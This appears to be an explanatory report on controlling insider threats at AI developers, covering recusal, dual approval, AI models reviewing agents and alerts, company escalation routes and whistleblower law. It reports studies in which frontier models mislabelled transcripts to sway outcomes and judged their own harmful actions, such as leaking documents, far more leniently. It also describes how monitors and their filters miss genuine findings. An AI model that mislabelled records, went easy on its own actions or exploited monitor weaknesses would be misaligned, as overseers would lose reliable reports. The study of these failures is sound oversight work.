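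An investigator looking for an unknown thief may need to compare the file transfers of 500 engineers. The software could replace their names with numbers and reveal a name only after a second person agrees that the evidence justifies it. This would make favouritism harder, although in a small company the investigator may recognise a colleague from the project he works on.

### Emergency access

Strict controls can delay a response when an agent is copying weights and the only authorised investigator is asleep. NIST therefore allows an audited override, which lets certain people bypass access controls in circumstances the organisation has defined beforehand. Its examples are a threat to human life and an event that endangers the organisation's critical work.

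An analyst who uses the override types a reason and gets access for perhaps an hour. The software immediately notifies someone outside his team. He can pause the agent or suspend an account, but he cannot close the alert, delete a file or change a log. The next working day, someone who took no part in the response reviews everything he did. If nobody completes that review, the software notifies someone more senior.

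People may come to use the emergency route because it is quicker, so the company should count how often each person uses it. An analyst who declares an emergency every week probably needs different permissions or has an improper motive. Reviewing the access afterwards cannot undo a disclosure, because an analyst who used an hour of emergency access to read a confidential file about a colleague will still remember what was in it.

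### Routing the analyst's alert

When the analyst from the earlier example spends an evening asking a helpful-only model about malicious software, her session triggers an alert at 9 p.m., and a copy of the log reaches the audit department's machine within seconds. The recusal software links the account to her and finds that everyone on shift is her teammate, so it sends the alert to a trained reviewer in another department. Her own queue contains no alerts about her when she arrives the next morning.

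The reviewer reads the transcript, then looks for a test plan. He gets the plan's creation date from the document system instead of asking the analyst for a copy, and asks the person named in the plan whether they knew about the test in advance. If the plan is genuine and the analyst's questions fit it, the reviewer proposes closing the case and a second approver agrees. An honest analyst loses very little, and if anyone raises the matter later, she has a better defence than her own word.

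If she was using the model for a private project, she cannot act on the alert, and the date on any test plan she writes that afternoon will show that she wrote it after the alert. The rules may even protect her from making things worse, since the company will judge only the private project and not an attempted cover-up.

The malicious analyst is harder to catch, because the test plan she prepared may satisfy the reviewer. Second approval of detector changes helps if the reviewer also checks the exceptions she requested earlier, because each request records a reason and another person's name. If she found a way to work without triggering an alert, neither recusal nor second approval would take place.

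If the alert had been about her manager, a reviewer in another department might still depend on that manager's goodwill, so the case would need to go to someone further from the team.

### Can a small team do this?

A company where only three people understand the monitoring can't easily find a reviewer, a second approver and a random re-reviewer who have no ties to one another. Outsiders can be worse judges. For example, an accountant who reads an agent's transcript may accept a false technical explanation that a colleague would spot immediately.

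NIST accepts that a small organisation may have to use assessors from the same management chain as the system's owner, and says that independence is still possible if independent experts carefully review the results. A small AI developer could likewise let a teammate investigate an alert and have an outside specialist, either kept under contract or borrowed from another department, check the case file. The teammate could explain in writing how the system works but would not make the decision. The specialist would have to check the explanation against the logs to avoid repeating the mistake of the controllers who believed Kerviel.

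Anthropic argued in its 2023 post that even new AI companies without large resources could adopt two-party control. This is plausible for approving access, which requires only a second competent engineer. It is less convincing for reviewing alerts about a colleague in a team of three, where any second engineer is likely to be that colleague's friend, rival or manager. A company that small may do best to start with separate logs, which take little daily work and preserve the evidence until an outsider can review it.

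### Who watches the watchers?

Every reviewer added to catch dishonest reviewers could be dishonest too. The small insider-threat team that Kelly described has access to all the organisation's data sources to pursue suspicious activity, which would make a job on that team attractive to a spy. A second team set up to watch the first could also be infiltrated, and a company cannot keep adding teams for ever.

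A developer can avoid an endless chain of reviewers by arranging the checks in a circle. Internal audit might keep the logs, corporate security might review alerts about the monitoring team, and the monitoring team might check how the auditors search the logs. No team would have enough access to commit an abuse and erase the evidence alone. NIST similarly suggests analyzing administrators' commands on a physically separate system, so that the administrators cannot interfere with the analysis.

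The benefit of involving a second group depends on how independent the two groups are. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being willing to hide a particular case. If an insider needs help from both and their willingness is independent, the chance that both would help is 0.25%. If both groups answer to one executive who wants the case hidden, and both would obey him, the second group adds no protection. Groups that review each other may also become lenient, because each knows the other will review it.

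A circle of internal checks can therefore deal with a dishonest analyst or even a dishonest team, but not with leaders who control every team in it. Cases involving such leaders need a reviewer they cannot dismiss.

### When delay is dangerous

Waiting for a second person to approve an action can let harm continue. NIST advises organisations to consider this risk before they require dual authorisation for actions that may be needed immediately for public safety. It says that organisations do not require two people to approve deleting or moving logs in such an emergency.

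Most of the conflict of interest disappears if the rules for pausing work differ from the rules for resuming it or closing an alert. Any analyst, even one with a personal stake, could pause a transfer or suspend an account at once. Two people with no stake in the alert would have to approve resuming the work or closing the alert. If the second approver did not respond within 30 minutes, the alert would stay open and go to someone more senior, and the pause would remain in place.

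Pausing a large training run wastes expensive computing time, and an insider could sabotage a project by repeatedly triggering false alarms. A reviewer should therefore examine every pause afterwards, as with emergency access. The power to pause should also be limited to reversible steps, because an analyst who wipes a computer, supposedly to contain an incident, may have destroyed the evidence against himself.

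Pausing a model could sometimes be dangerous, for example if it is helping to defend a network against an attack. The company therefore has to decide in advance who may keep the system running, and a two-person rule cannot make that person's judgement safe.

Kelly said that security trades off against convenience, calling it "one over convenience", and that most minor violations come from people trying to get their work done. Shlegeris suggested that constant shortcuts make a malicious insider harder to notice. If the review rules are so slow that honest analysts routinely work around them, those workarounds may hide the behaviour the rules were meant to expose.

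### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for these controls varies widely in quality. It is strongest for hash chains. If the cryptography is sound and the administrator cannot tamper with the signed hashes, a changed entry will not match them. The arithmetic behind the sampling figures is also reliable, but the figures don't measure how well a real reviewer would judge the cases.

There is much less evidence about how often people obey or defeat the other rules. Gardner and colleagues draw on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. These cases reveal a lot about how insiders cause harm, but they leave out insiders whom nobody caught. Court cases alone also cannot show how many incidents separation of duties prevented, which would require comparing similar organisations with and without the control. The handbook acknowledges that dependable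 data is scarce, partly because information about potential insiders is so personal.

For its work on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. The experts sometimes disagreed significantly. RAND also looked for real cases of each method of attack. Such cases are good evidence that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how often a defence stops them. RAND's 2026 work on protecting research techniques identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes five levels of security, in a framework that RAND calls descriptive rather than prescriptive.

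Kelly was asked whether the American government, with about four million people cleared to see secrets, was good at stopping insiders. He said he did not think anybody knew, because there was no obvious way to measure it. There is even less evidence for automatic recusal of analysts and case numbers for searches about colleagues. Both are sensible extensions of professional custom in auditing and security, but none of these works reports a trial of either.

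Companies could produce better evidence by testing their own review process. A company could plant artificial cases among its closed alerts, some of them improperly closed, and count how many of the improper closures the second reviewers catch. If they caught 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Kelly described a similar test in American airport security, which runs prohibited items past its screeners to see whether they find them. NIST's catalogue already allows for unannounced assessments of insider threats.

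The test would have to include awkward cases, such as an alert closed by a popular manager or a false explanation that the whole team tends to believe. It should examine the review process without tempting employees into wrongdoing. Kelly warned that undercover stings on staff are expensive and risk entrapment, and that investigators normally need grounds for suspicion first. He was more relaxed about fake phishing emails, which employers send all the time, and said he had never heard of anyone losing a job for falling for one.

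## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

Recusal, second approval and random re-review need people who understand the company's systems and have no stake in the case. A small developer soon runs out of such people. AI models could do some of this reviewing. OpenAI already has agents that investigate suspicious activity by other agents, and Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks by its customers with little or no human involvement.

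A model's main advantage is that it can read far more than people can. When Anthropic searched the transcripts from its contractor platforms, a model covered everything people had typed in 133 million exchanges. Coverage matters most against an insider who needs to close only one alert. A careful person who re-reviewed a random 5% of closed alerts would have only about a 4% chance of catching that insider. A much worse reviewer that read every closed alert but recognised only half of the improper closures would have a 50% chance. But full coverage is expensive, and Anthropic's monitors still only sample most kinds of internal traffic.

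A model also has no career to protect and no friendship with the engineer named in the alert, but it may still favour one outcome. In an updated report on agentic misalignment, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they do not show how often this would happen in practice.

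A company can test whether an AI reviewer applies the same written rule equally to a junior engineer and a director. It gives the model the same record twice, changes only the job title, and compares the verdicts. This works less well with a human reviewer, who would remember the first version. The test is worth running because *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a study of nine models as judges, found that DeepSeek-V3 answered only 50.5% of factual questions correctly in a test of bias towards authority. The company could also remove names and titles before the model reads the record.

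### Who controls the reviewer?

Someone inside the company chooses the model, writes its instructions and receives its output. If the head of security does all this and the alert concerns one of their own decisions, they still have a conflict of interest, because they control the AI reviewer instead of doing the review themselves.

A monitor's instructions define what counts as a problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists what Anthropic's monitors look for in the work of internal agents: serious violations of the user's intent, deception of the user, sabotage of the task, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that weakens the company's security. If an engineer at Anthropic told her agent to copy model weights to an unapproved location, the agent would be following her intent, so the monitor would have to recognise the copying as a threat to security. A monitor instructed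 mainly to catch disobedient agents may work poorly when an agent obeys a dishonest employee.

Whoever sets the filter on an AI reviewer's output also decides which genuine alerts people never see. The filter on Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine findings. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for a strict filter, since its researchers have time to read only a few records.

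A biased instruction affects every case the model reviews, not just the share that one biased analyst would handle. But an auditor can read the instruction, which isn't possible with an analyst's motives. A company that keeps every version of the reviewer's instructions may therefore have better evidence about its reviewer than it would have about a human team. If one engineer can edit the instructions alone, the company is probably worse off than with a human team, because outsiders would not see the effects as they did with Grok.

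### Models that judge their own work

Even if nobody interferes with its instructions, an AI reviewer may be judging its own work or that of a closely related model. This second form of self-review is already routine. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, and thezvi reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reviews proposed code changes. Claude models also monitor Anthropic's internal agents and check the company's training tasks for incentives to seek power.

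Language models can favour their own writing. In 2024 one group showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had produced and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Such a preference can be legitimate, because a strong model's answer may be the best one. In more recent experiments, researchers try to distinguish bias from a justified preference for better answers.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keeping the work the same and changing how the model encountered it. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch, a small change to fix a real software fault, and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. Sometimes it gave the rating in the conversation in which it had written the patch. For comparison, it rated the same patch in a new conversation, where the patch appeared as material from a user. The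 researchers ran the project's own tests to see whether the patch worked.

They measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For patches by GPT-5, the score was 0.99 when the rating came in a new conversation, 0.92 when it came in a follow-up question, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The judge therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation and about 11 in 100 in a single reply. The ratings became more lenient mainly for faulty patches.

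Some shifts were much larger. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security weakness. In a simulated office where an agent could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 when it rated the action in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just taken the action itself. Reversals in which a model judged its own action more harshly were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

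The bias did not appear for every model in every test. The tasks were also short, so the size of the effect in a day-long agent session is unknown. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which relies on Claude to monitor Claude, so the finding is inconvenient for their employer.

Merely telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another. Anthropic ran a similar test, telling Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether they rated it more favourably. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card (Anthropic's published test results) for Claude Mythos Preview, the two strongest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, shifted by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The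 result for the strongest models is reassuring, but the test relied on a statement of authorship, which also had little influence in the patch experiments, so it cannot rule out leniency in a model that judges an action it has just taken.

Models may also be lenient with related models. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether models' responses were acceptable. Judges were less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family, even after the analysis adjusted for differences in the judges' strictness and the quality of the models' answers. The effect was modest and left the comparison between the models largely unchanged.

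An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (2025), found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models in their own families. The self-bias was about as large as a score difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which could change a close ranking but would hardly make a flagrant breach look harmless. Weaker Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), by contrast, found that the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family favoured themselves less. A company therefore cannot assume that a newer or bigger model will be a fairer judge.

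These results suggest that how a company sets up the review matters more than which model it uses. Anthropic's monitors read records afterwards, outside the agent's own session, so they probably avoid the largest effect that Khullar and colleagues found. They could still share an agent's mistaken assumptions, as analysts on the same team may, and fail to flag a harmful action even without favouritism.

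### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic has also used Claude to review its own conduct. Its August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude Mythos 5's review of a draft of the report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web.

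The review opened with a declaration of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the text candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned, although the company could have published an abstracted version. The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the company's risk rating.

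Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it still published the report.

The criticisms are stronger evidence than the praise because they concern specific matters that a person with access could check, and because Anthropic had a reason to leave them out. The praise could mean that the draft was accurate, that the model was lenient, or that 24 minutes was too short to find the worst omissions. Claude could also search only what staff had written down and the company had made available, so it could not have found a decision reached in a private conversation.

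The ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, as thezvi notes, so even a perfect search could not have settled whether "low" was right for the danger of misaligned models. thezvi was inclined to choose "medium".

Anthropic also chose the reviewer and the question, and it could have declined to publish the answer. An outside reviewer has more control over publication, though less access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February 2026 Risk Report, lists what the group received, including five passages redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) said it would publish a further review if later changes to the report materially affected its opinions, a promise Claude could not make. A company could make an AI review more credible by committing in advance to publish the first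 one it runs, whatever the result, along with the exact instructions.

### Which remedies have been tested?

A company could use another developer's model as the reviewer. *CAREBench* gives some reason to expect that an unrelated model would be less lenient, and *Chain-of-Models* tested the idea more directly by giving judges factual exam questions with misleading cues, then having a second model audit their answers. An auditor from the same family as the judge recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. Auditors from other families had different weaknesses, so the best choice depended on the type of bias. No model reached 91% accuracy on all four types of cue. The experiment used exam questions, not insider investigations. In an investigation, the company would also have to show its confidential records to a competitor's model. And if the same manager writes the instructions, the model's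 origin may make little difference.

The obvious way to protect the instructions is to put them under the same change control as a detection rule. The company should also be able to prove which model produced a verdict. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether output came from a specific set of model weights. To do this, it began attaching digital signatures to all the text its models produce internally. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault, but that is a limited test of the technology. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether change control stops an insider from biasing a reviewer's instructions.

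Companies already have people check a sample of the model's results, but often only the ones it flagged. After the search of contractor transcripts, Anthropic's staff read 92 of the flagged ones. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a sample of those the model had passed as harmless, which would let the company estimate how much the model missed. Even a large sample could miss rare abuses. If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the model had passed and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. Among 133 million exchanges, there could still be up to about 133,000 cases of misuse.

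A check that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Anthropic used to examine a representative sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the principles it sets for Claude. It stopped doing this routinely because the process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later rerun also flagged nothing. There may have been no conflicts left to find, or the process and the existing reviews may have missed the same ones. A company can distinguish between these explanations by planting test cases, which it could also use on its human reviewers.

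Developers have done some testing of this kind on the monitors that watch AI agents. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident to its new monitors. A METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about, according to thezvi. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) originally gave the impression that an earlier test was broader than it was. Three days later, the company corrected it to say that the testers had attacked one key component, not the full system.

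The source of the planted cases also affects the results. Khullar and colleagues found that a model could score 0.99 on another model's patches and 0.89 on its own, so a test that uses only other models' work can make a self-reviewing model look more reliable than it is. For insider risk, the cases should include alerts about managers and about the people who write the reviewer's instructions, and neither group should choose the cases. No developer appears to have published results from such a test.

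## Where does an alert go when it concerns a manager or the company itself?

A human or AI reviewer who correctly judges an alert about a director still needs somebody with the power to act on it. Suppose the investigator in the example of the copied weights finds that the engineer was following orders from the head of research, who wanted to try the unreleased model outside the approved zone before a deadline. The investigator's manager may answer to the head of research, or to the chief executive who set the deadline. As an alert rises through a company, it usually reaches people with more authority, but they may also have more to lose from it. At Uber, for example, the security chief concealed the 2016 breach.

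When an alert concerns a manager or the company itself, the value of an escalation route depends on who appoints the final recipient, whether executives can bypass them, and whether they can stop the work.

### OpenAI's advisers and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms. The same person makes all final decisions and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The group can therefore only recommend a halt, not order one, and a member who recommends too many may not be reappointed. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, so they may be able to find out if leadership overruled it.

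The group judges models and their safeguards, so a complaint that the head of research broke the storage rules may never reach it. An employee who thinks someone has violated the framework can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which the company published in October 2024. Earlier that year, OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations appropriately, but it does not specify who would investigate a report accusing the chief executive.

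The Safety and Security Committee is further from management. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and oversees safety across the organisation. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI testing for the American government, will join the committee.

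The committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them or require a different course. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that also let the committee demand safety measures, up to halting a model's release. On paper, this is the strongest power to stop work in any of OpenAI's published routes. But the terms refer to releases, so an order to stop using a model inside the company might have to rely on the board's more general authority.

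The committee also has to know about a problem before it can stop it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes regular reports on technical assessments and meetings between the committee and the company's safety and security teams. If the head of research has persuaded those teams that the copying was harmless, the committee may never hear of it. Something similar happened to an earlier OpenAI board. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the test only because an employee approached one of them after a long board meeting at which management had not mentioned it.

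Formal authority can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A director considering an order that the chief executive opposes would probably remember this, although the dispute was not about a single safety alert.

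These arrangements may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified a model under it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and another before its release. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves open who decides which cases the group sees, and an executive with a stake in a case would want to make that decision.

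### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's route starts with its Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, gave the officer more formal power than OpenAI's advisers have. The chief executive and the officer both had to approve important decisions about models. They also had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a deployment under the policy.

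Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously. The policy committed the company to protecting them from retaliation, and it required a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. This is a form of recusal, and the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent. This recusal rule covered only the officer, so a report about the chief executive would still have gone first to a colleague who made decisions with him.

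The officer was not independent of research either. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from another co-founder. Kaplan had the standing to resist a chief executive, and few people understood the models better. But if an alert concerned a research project he had approved, he would have faced the self-review threat that the accountants' code describes.

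The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust to elect a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority, but electing directors is a slow way to deal with an alert that needs an answer the same night. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

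The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that when a model reaches a warning threshold, an appropriate corporate body will review and approve the plan for dealing with it. It gives three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A council could hold up a release by refusing to approve a plan, but all three consist of people inside the company, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council. The framework was written for test results about models, so an employee with evidence against a manager would have to use Google's ordinary channels for reporting misconduct.

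### Safety staff inside research, or apart from it

Most alerts never reach a board, so whom the safety staff report to matters more often. OpenAI changed that reporting line in July 2026. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and chief research officer Mark Chen told employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had the new title of vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has merged safety into research. OpenAI had also dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

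Chen argued that safety work should influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. In the example of the copied weights, a safety researcher who sat with the research team might have heard about the plan before anyone copied a file and suggested a safer way to run the test. An outsider might get the alert hours later and need another day to understand it.

Critics reply that safety staff who report within research have less power to delay a product. The head of research in the example could influence the pay, projects and promotion of the person reviewing his order. Budgets create a subtler conflict, because an executive responsible for both research and safety has to take computing power for monitoring from the machines that train the models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs roughly 20% more computing power. The executive could order or cut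 that monitoring without negotiating with another department.

A second change, a few weeks later, is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

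The two accounts are closer than they sound. According to The Next Web, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement is mainly about whether several specialists under one head of safety still count as a team. For an analyst with an urgent warning, it matters more whether one person can see all of a model's dangers together and tell the chief executive to wait. OpenAI says that person is Jain. If the July arrangement still applied, she reported to an executive who also ran research.

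The Next Web makes a fair argument for spreading the work out, since a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. It also notes that OpenAI slowed its next model in August, after the reported change, so the new structure did not prevent a pause. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and the Hugging Face break-in had already made the danger public. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat a warning that only its staff knew about.

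Frequent reorganisation can also make published routes out of date. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. By mid-August the head of safety systems had left and the head of preparedness had moved to other work.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a way to get the benefits of both arrangements. A company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executives who run research and product development own the risks their work creates, and a different executive supports and monitors how they manage those risks. The second executive must not run research or product development. Under this model, Glaese could own the risks of OpenAI's research, but somebody else would have to check how she managed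 them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the board of its Irish subsidiary the task of overseeing risk for EU purposes. The framework does not identify an executive who does the checking, although the company may have one.

### Duties with no named owner

Companies' published policies often state when work should stop without saying who must stop it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy used in the comparison, so the comparison doesn't show what would make Anthropic halt work now.

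*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) tries to identify who carries out such commitments. It uses three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. One method is meant for checking a system's design before anyone builds it. The analyst takes a description of how the system should work, lists every action that is supposed to keep it safe, and asks who performs each action, how that person learns that it is needed, and whether different people's responsibilities fit together.

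No AI developer publishes such a description, so the researchers assembled one for an imaginary company from developers' safety policies, risk reports and the law. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents were fairly detailed about technical controls, such as monitoring and access restrictions, but much less detailed about who runs them.

Four duties had no named owner: keeping the access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it every quarter, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. This is especially awkward for the risk assessments and summaries, because California law requires them. The researchers also found a named role that could extend a model's use before an audit had finished, but none that could withdraw that permission. In the example of the copied weights, a manager could let engineers use the model early, and an analyst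 who later wanted that permission revoked would not know whom to ask.

The documents also left out who writes the rules that the technical controls enforce. Reviewers at the imaginary company check each change to its code separately. If no one is responsible for the access policy as a whole, two hundred reasonable exceptions could together open a serious gap without anyone noticing.

One hazard identified using another of the three methods is that an order to shut down an AI agent arrives after the agent has done harm, either because the warning was stuck in a queue or because the company's decision procedure took too long. Each additional person in an escalation route adds to that delay, unless an analyst can pause the agent first.

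Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. A company may have assigned a duty internally without saying so publicly. Other analysts might have described the imaginary company differently, and the team used language models to help read the documents and suggest hazards, although people reviewed the results. Combining several companies' policies can also hide what a particular company has. OpenAI, for example, names its chief executive as the final decision-maker on deployment. But a general power to decide is different from a duty to respond to an alert, and it offers little help if the alert is about the chief executive.

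### California's protection for safety staff

An employee who finds every internal route blocked may want to take the matter outside the company. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected some employees since January 2026. A developer of frontier models may not prevent them from disclosing certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague covered by the same rules who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not punish them for doing so. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

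The disclosure must concern either a violation of the law's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk broadly means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these, but does not have to be right.

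The harm from a buried alert would often fall far short of 50 casualties, so the protection for reporting violations may be more useful. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must comply with the safety framework they publish. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the head of research buried an alert in breach of the published framework, or the company then told the public that its controls had worked, an analyst could report a violation. A breach of the framework is harder to show if the framework doesn't specify who has to act.

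Large developers must also give these employees an internal way to report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and its response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

If a report accuses one of those officers or directors of wrongdoing, the duty to share it "shall not apply" to the accused person. This lifts the company's obligation to show that person the report, but does not expressly forbid anyone from doing so. The exception also does not cover a powerful manager who is neither an officer nor a director, and the law does not specify who should run the process. A company could follow the text and still let a lawyer who answers to the accused executive handle the reports. A careful company would give the job to someone who reports to the independent directors.

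An employee who is punished for making a protected report can sue. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The attorney general can act on what employees disclose. He can also sue under other laws, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under public-nuisance and unfair-competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

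SB 53's main weakness is how many people it leaves out. It protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The analyst who triages alerts probably qualifies, but the engineer who was ordered to copy the weights may not, although she knows about the order first-hand. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule. SB 53 does not protect contractors. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks.

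### Europe and New York

The European Union protects many more people. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report.

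Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and an impartial person or department to follow up reports. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to say what they have done about it. A worker can skip this channel and go directly to the authorities. Going to the press is riskier, because the directive protects it mainly when earlier reports have led to no appropriate action, when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or when the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach properly. If an employer punishes someone after a protected report, a court will presume retaliation until the employer proves otherwise.

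The directive also has gaps. To be protected, a worker who reports a danger needs reasonable grounds to think it involves a breach of the AI Act. Each member state applies the directive through national law and can choose whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. An engineer working for an American company in San Francisco would probably struggle to use any of these laws against the company, even if the model was on sale in Europe.

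The EU code of practice might help such an engineer, because its safety commitments concern the developer's whole organisation. It lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks from its models. Retaliation includes bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace. But the code is voluntary, and it presents these measures as examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, has sections on promoting this kind of risk culture and on defining responsibilities. A worker who lost her job could point to her employer's promise, but it would not give her the clear right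 to sue that a statute does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety and incident-reporting duties on large developers but has no whistleblower section. Workers there depend on the state's general labour law, which is broader than California's in two respects. It covers individual freelancers, and it protects someone who reasonably believes the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when they reasonably expect that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

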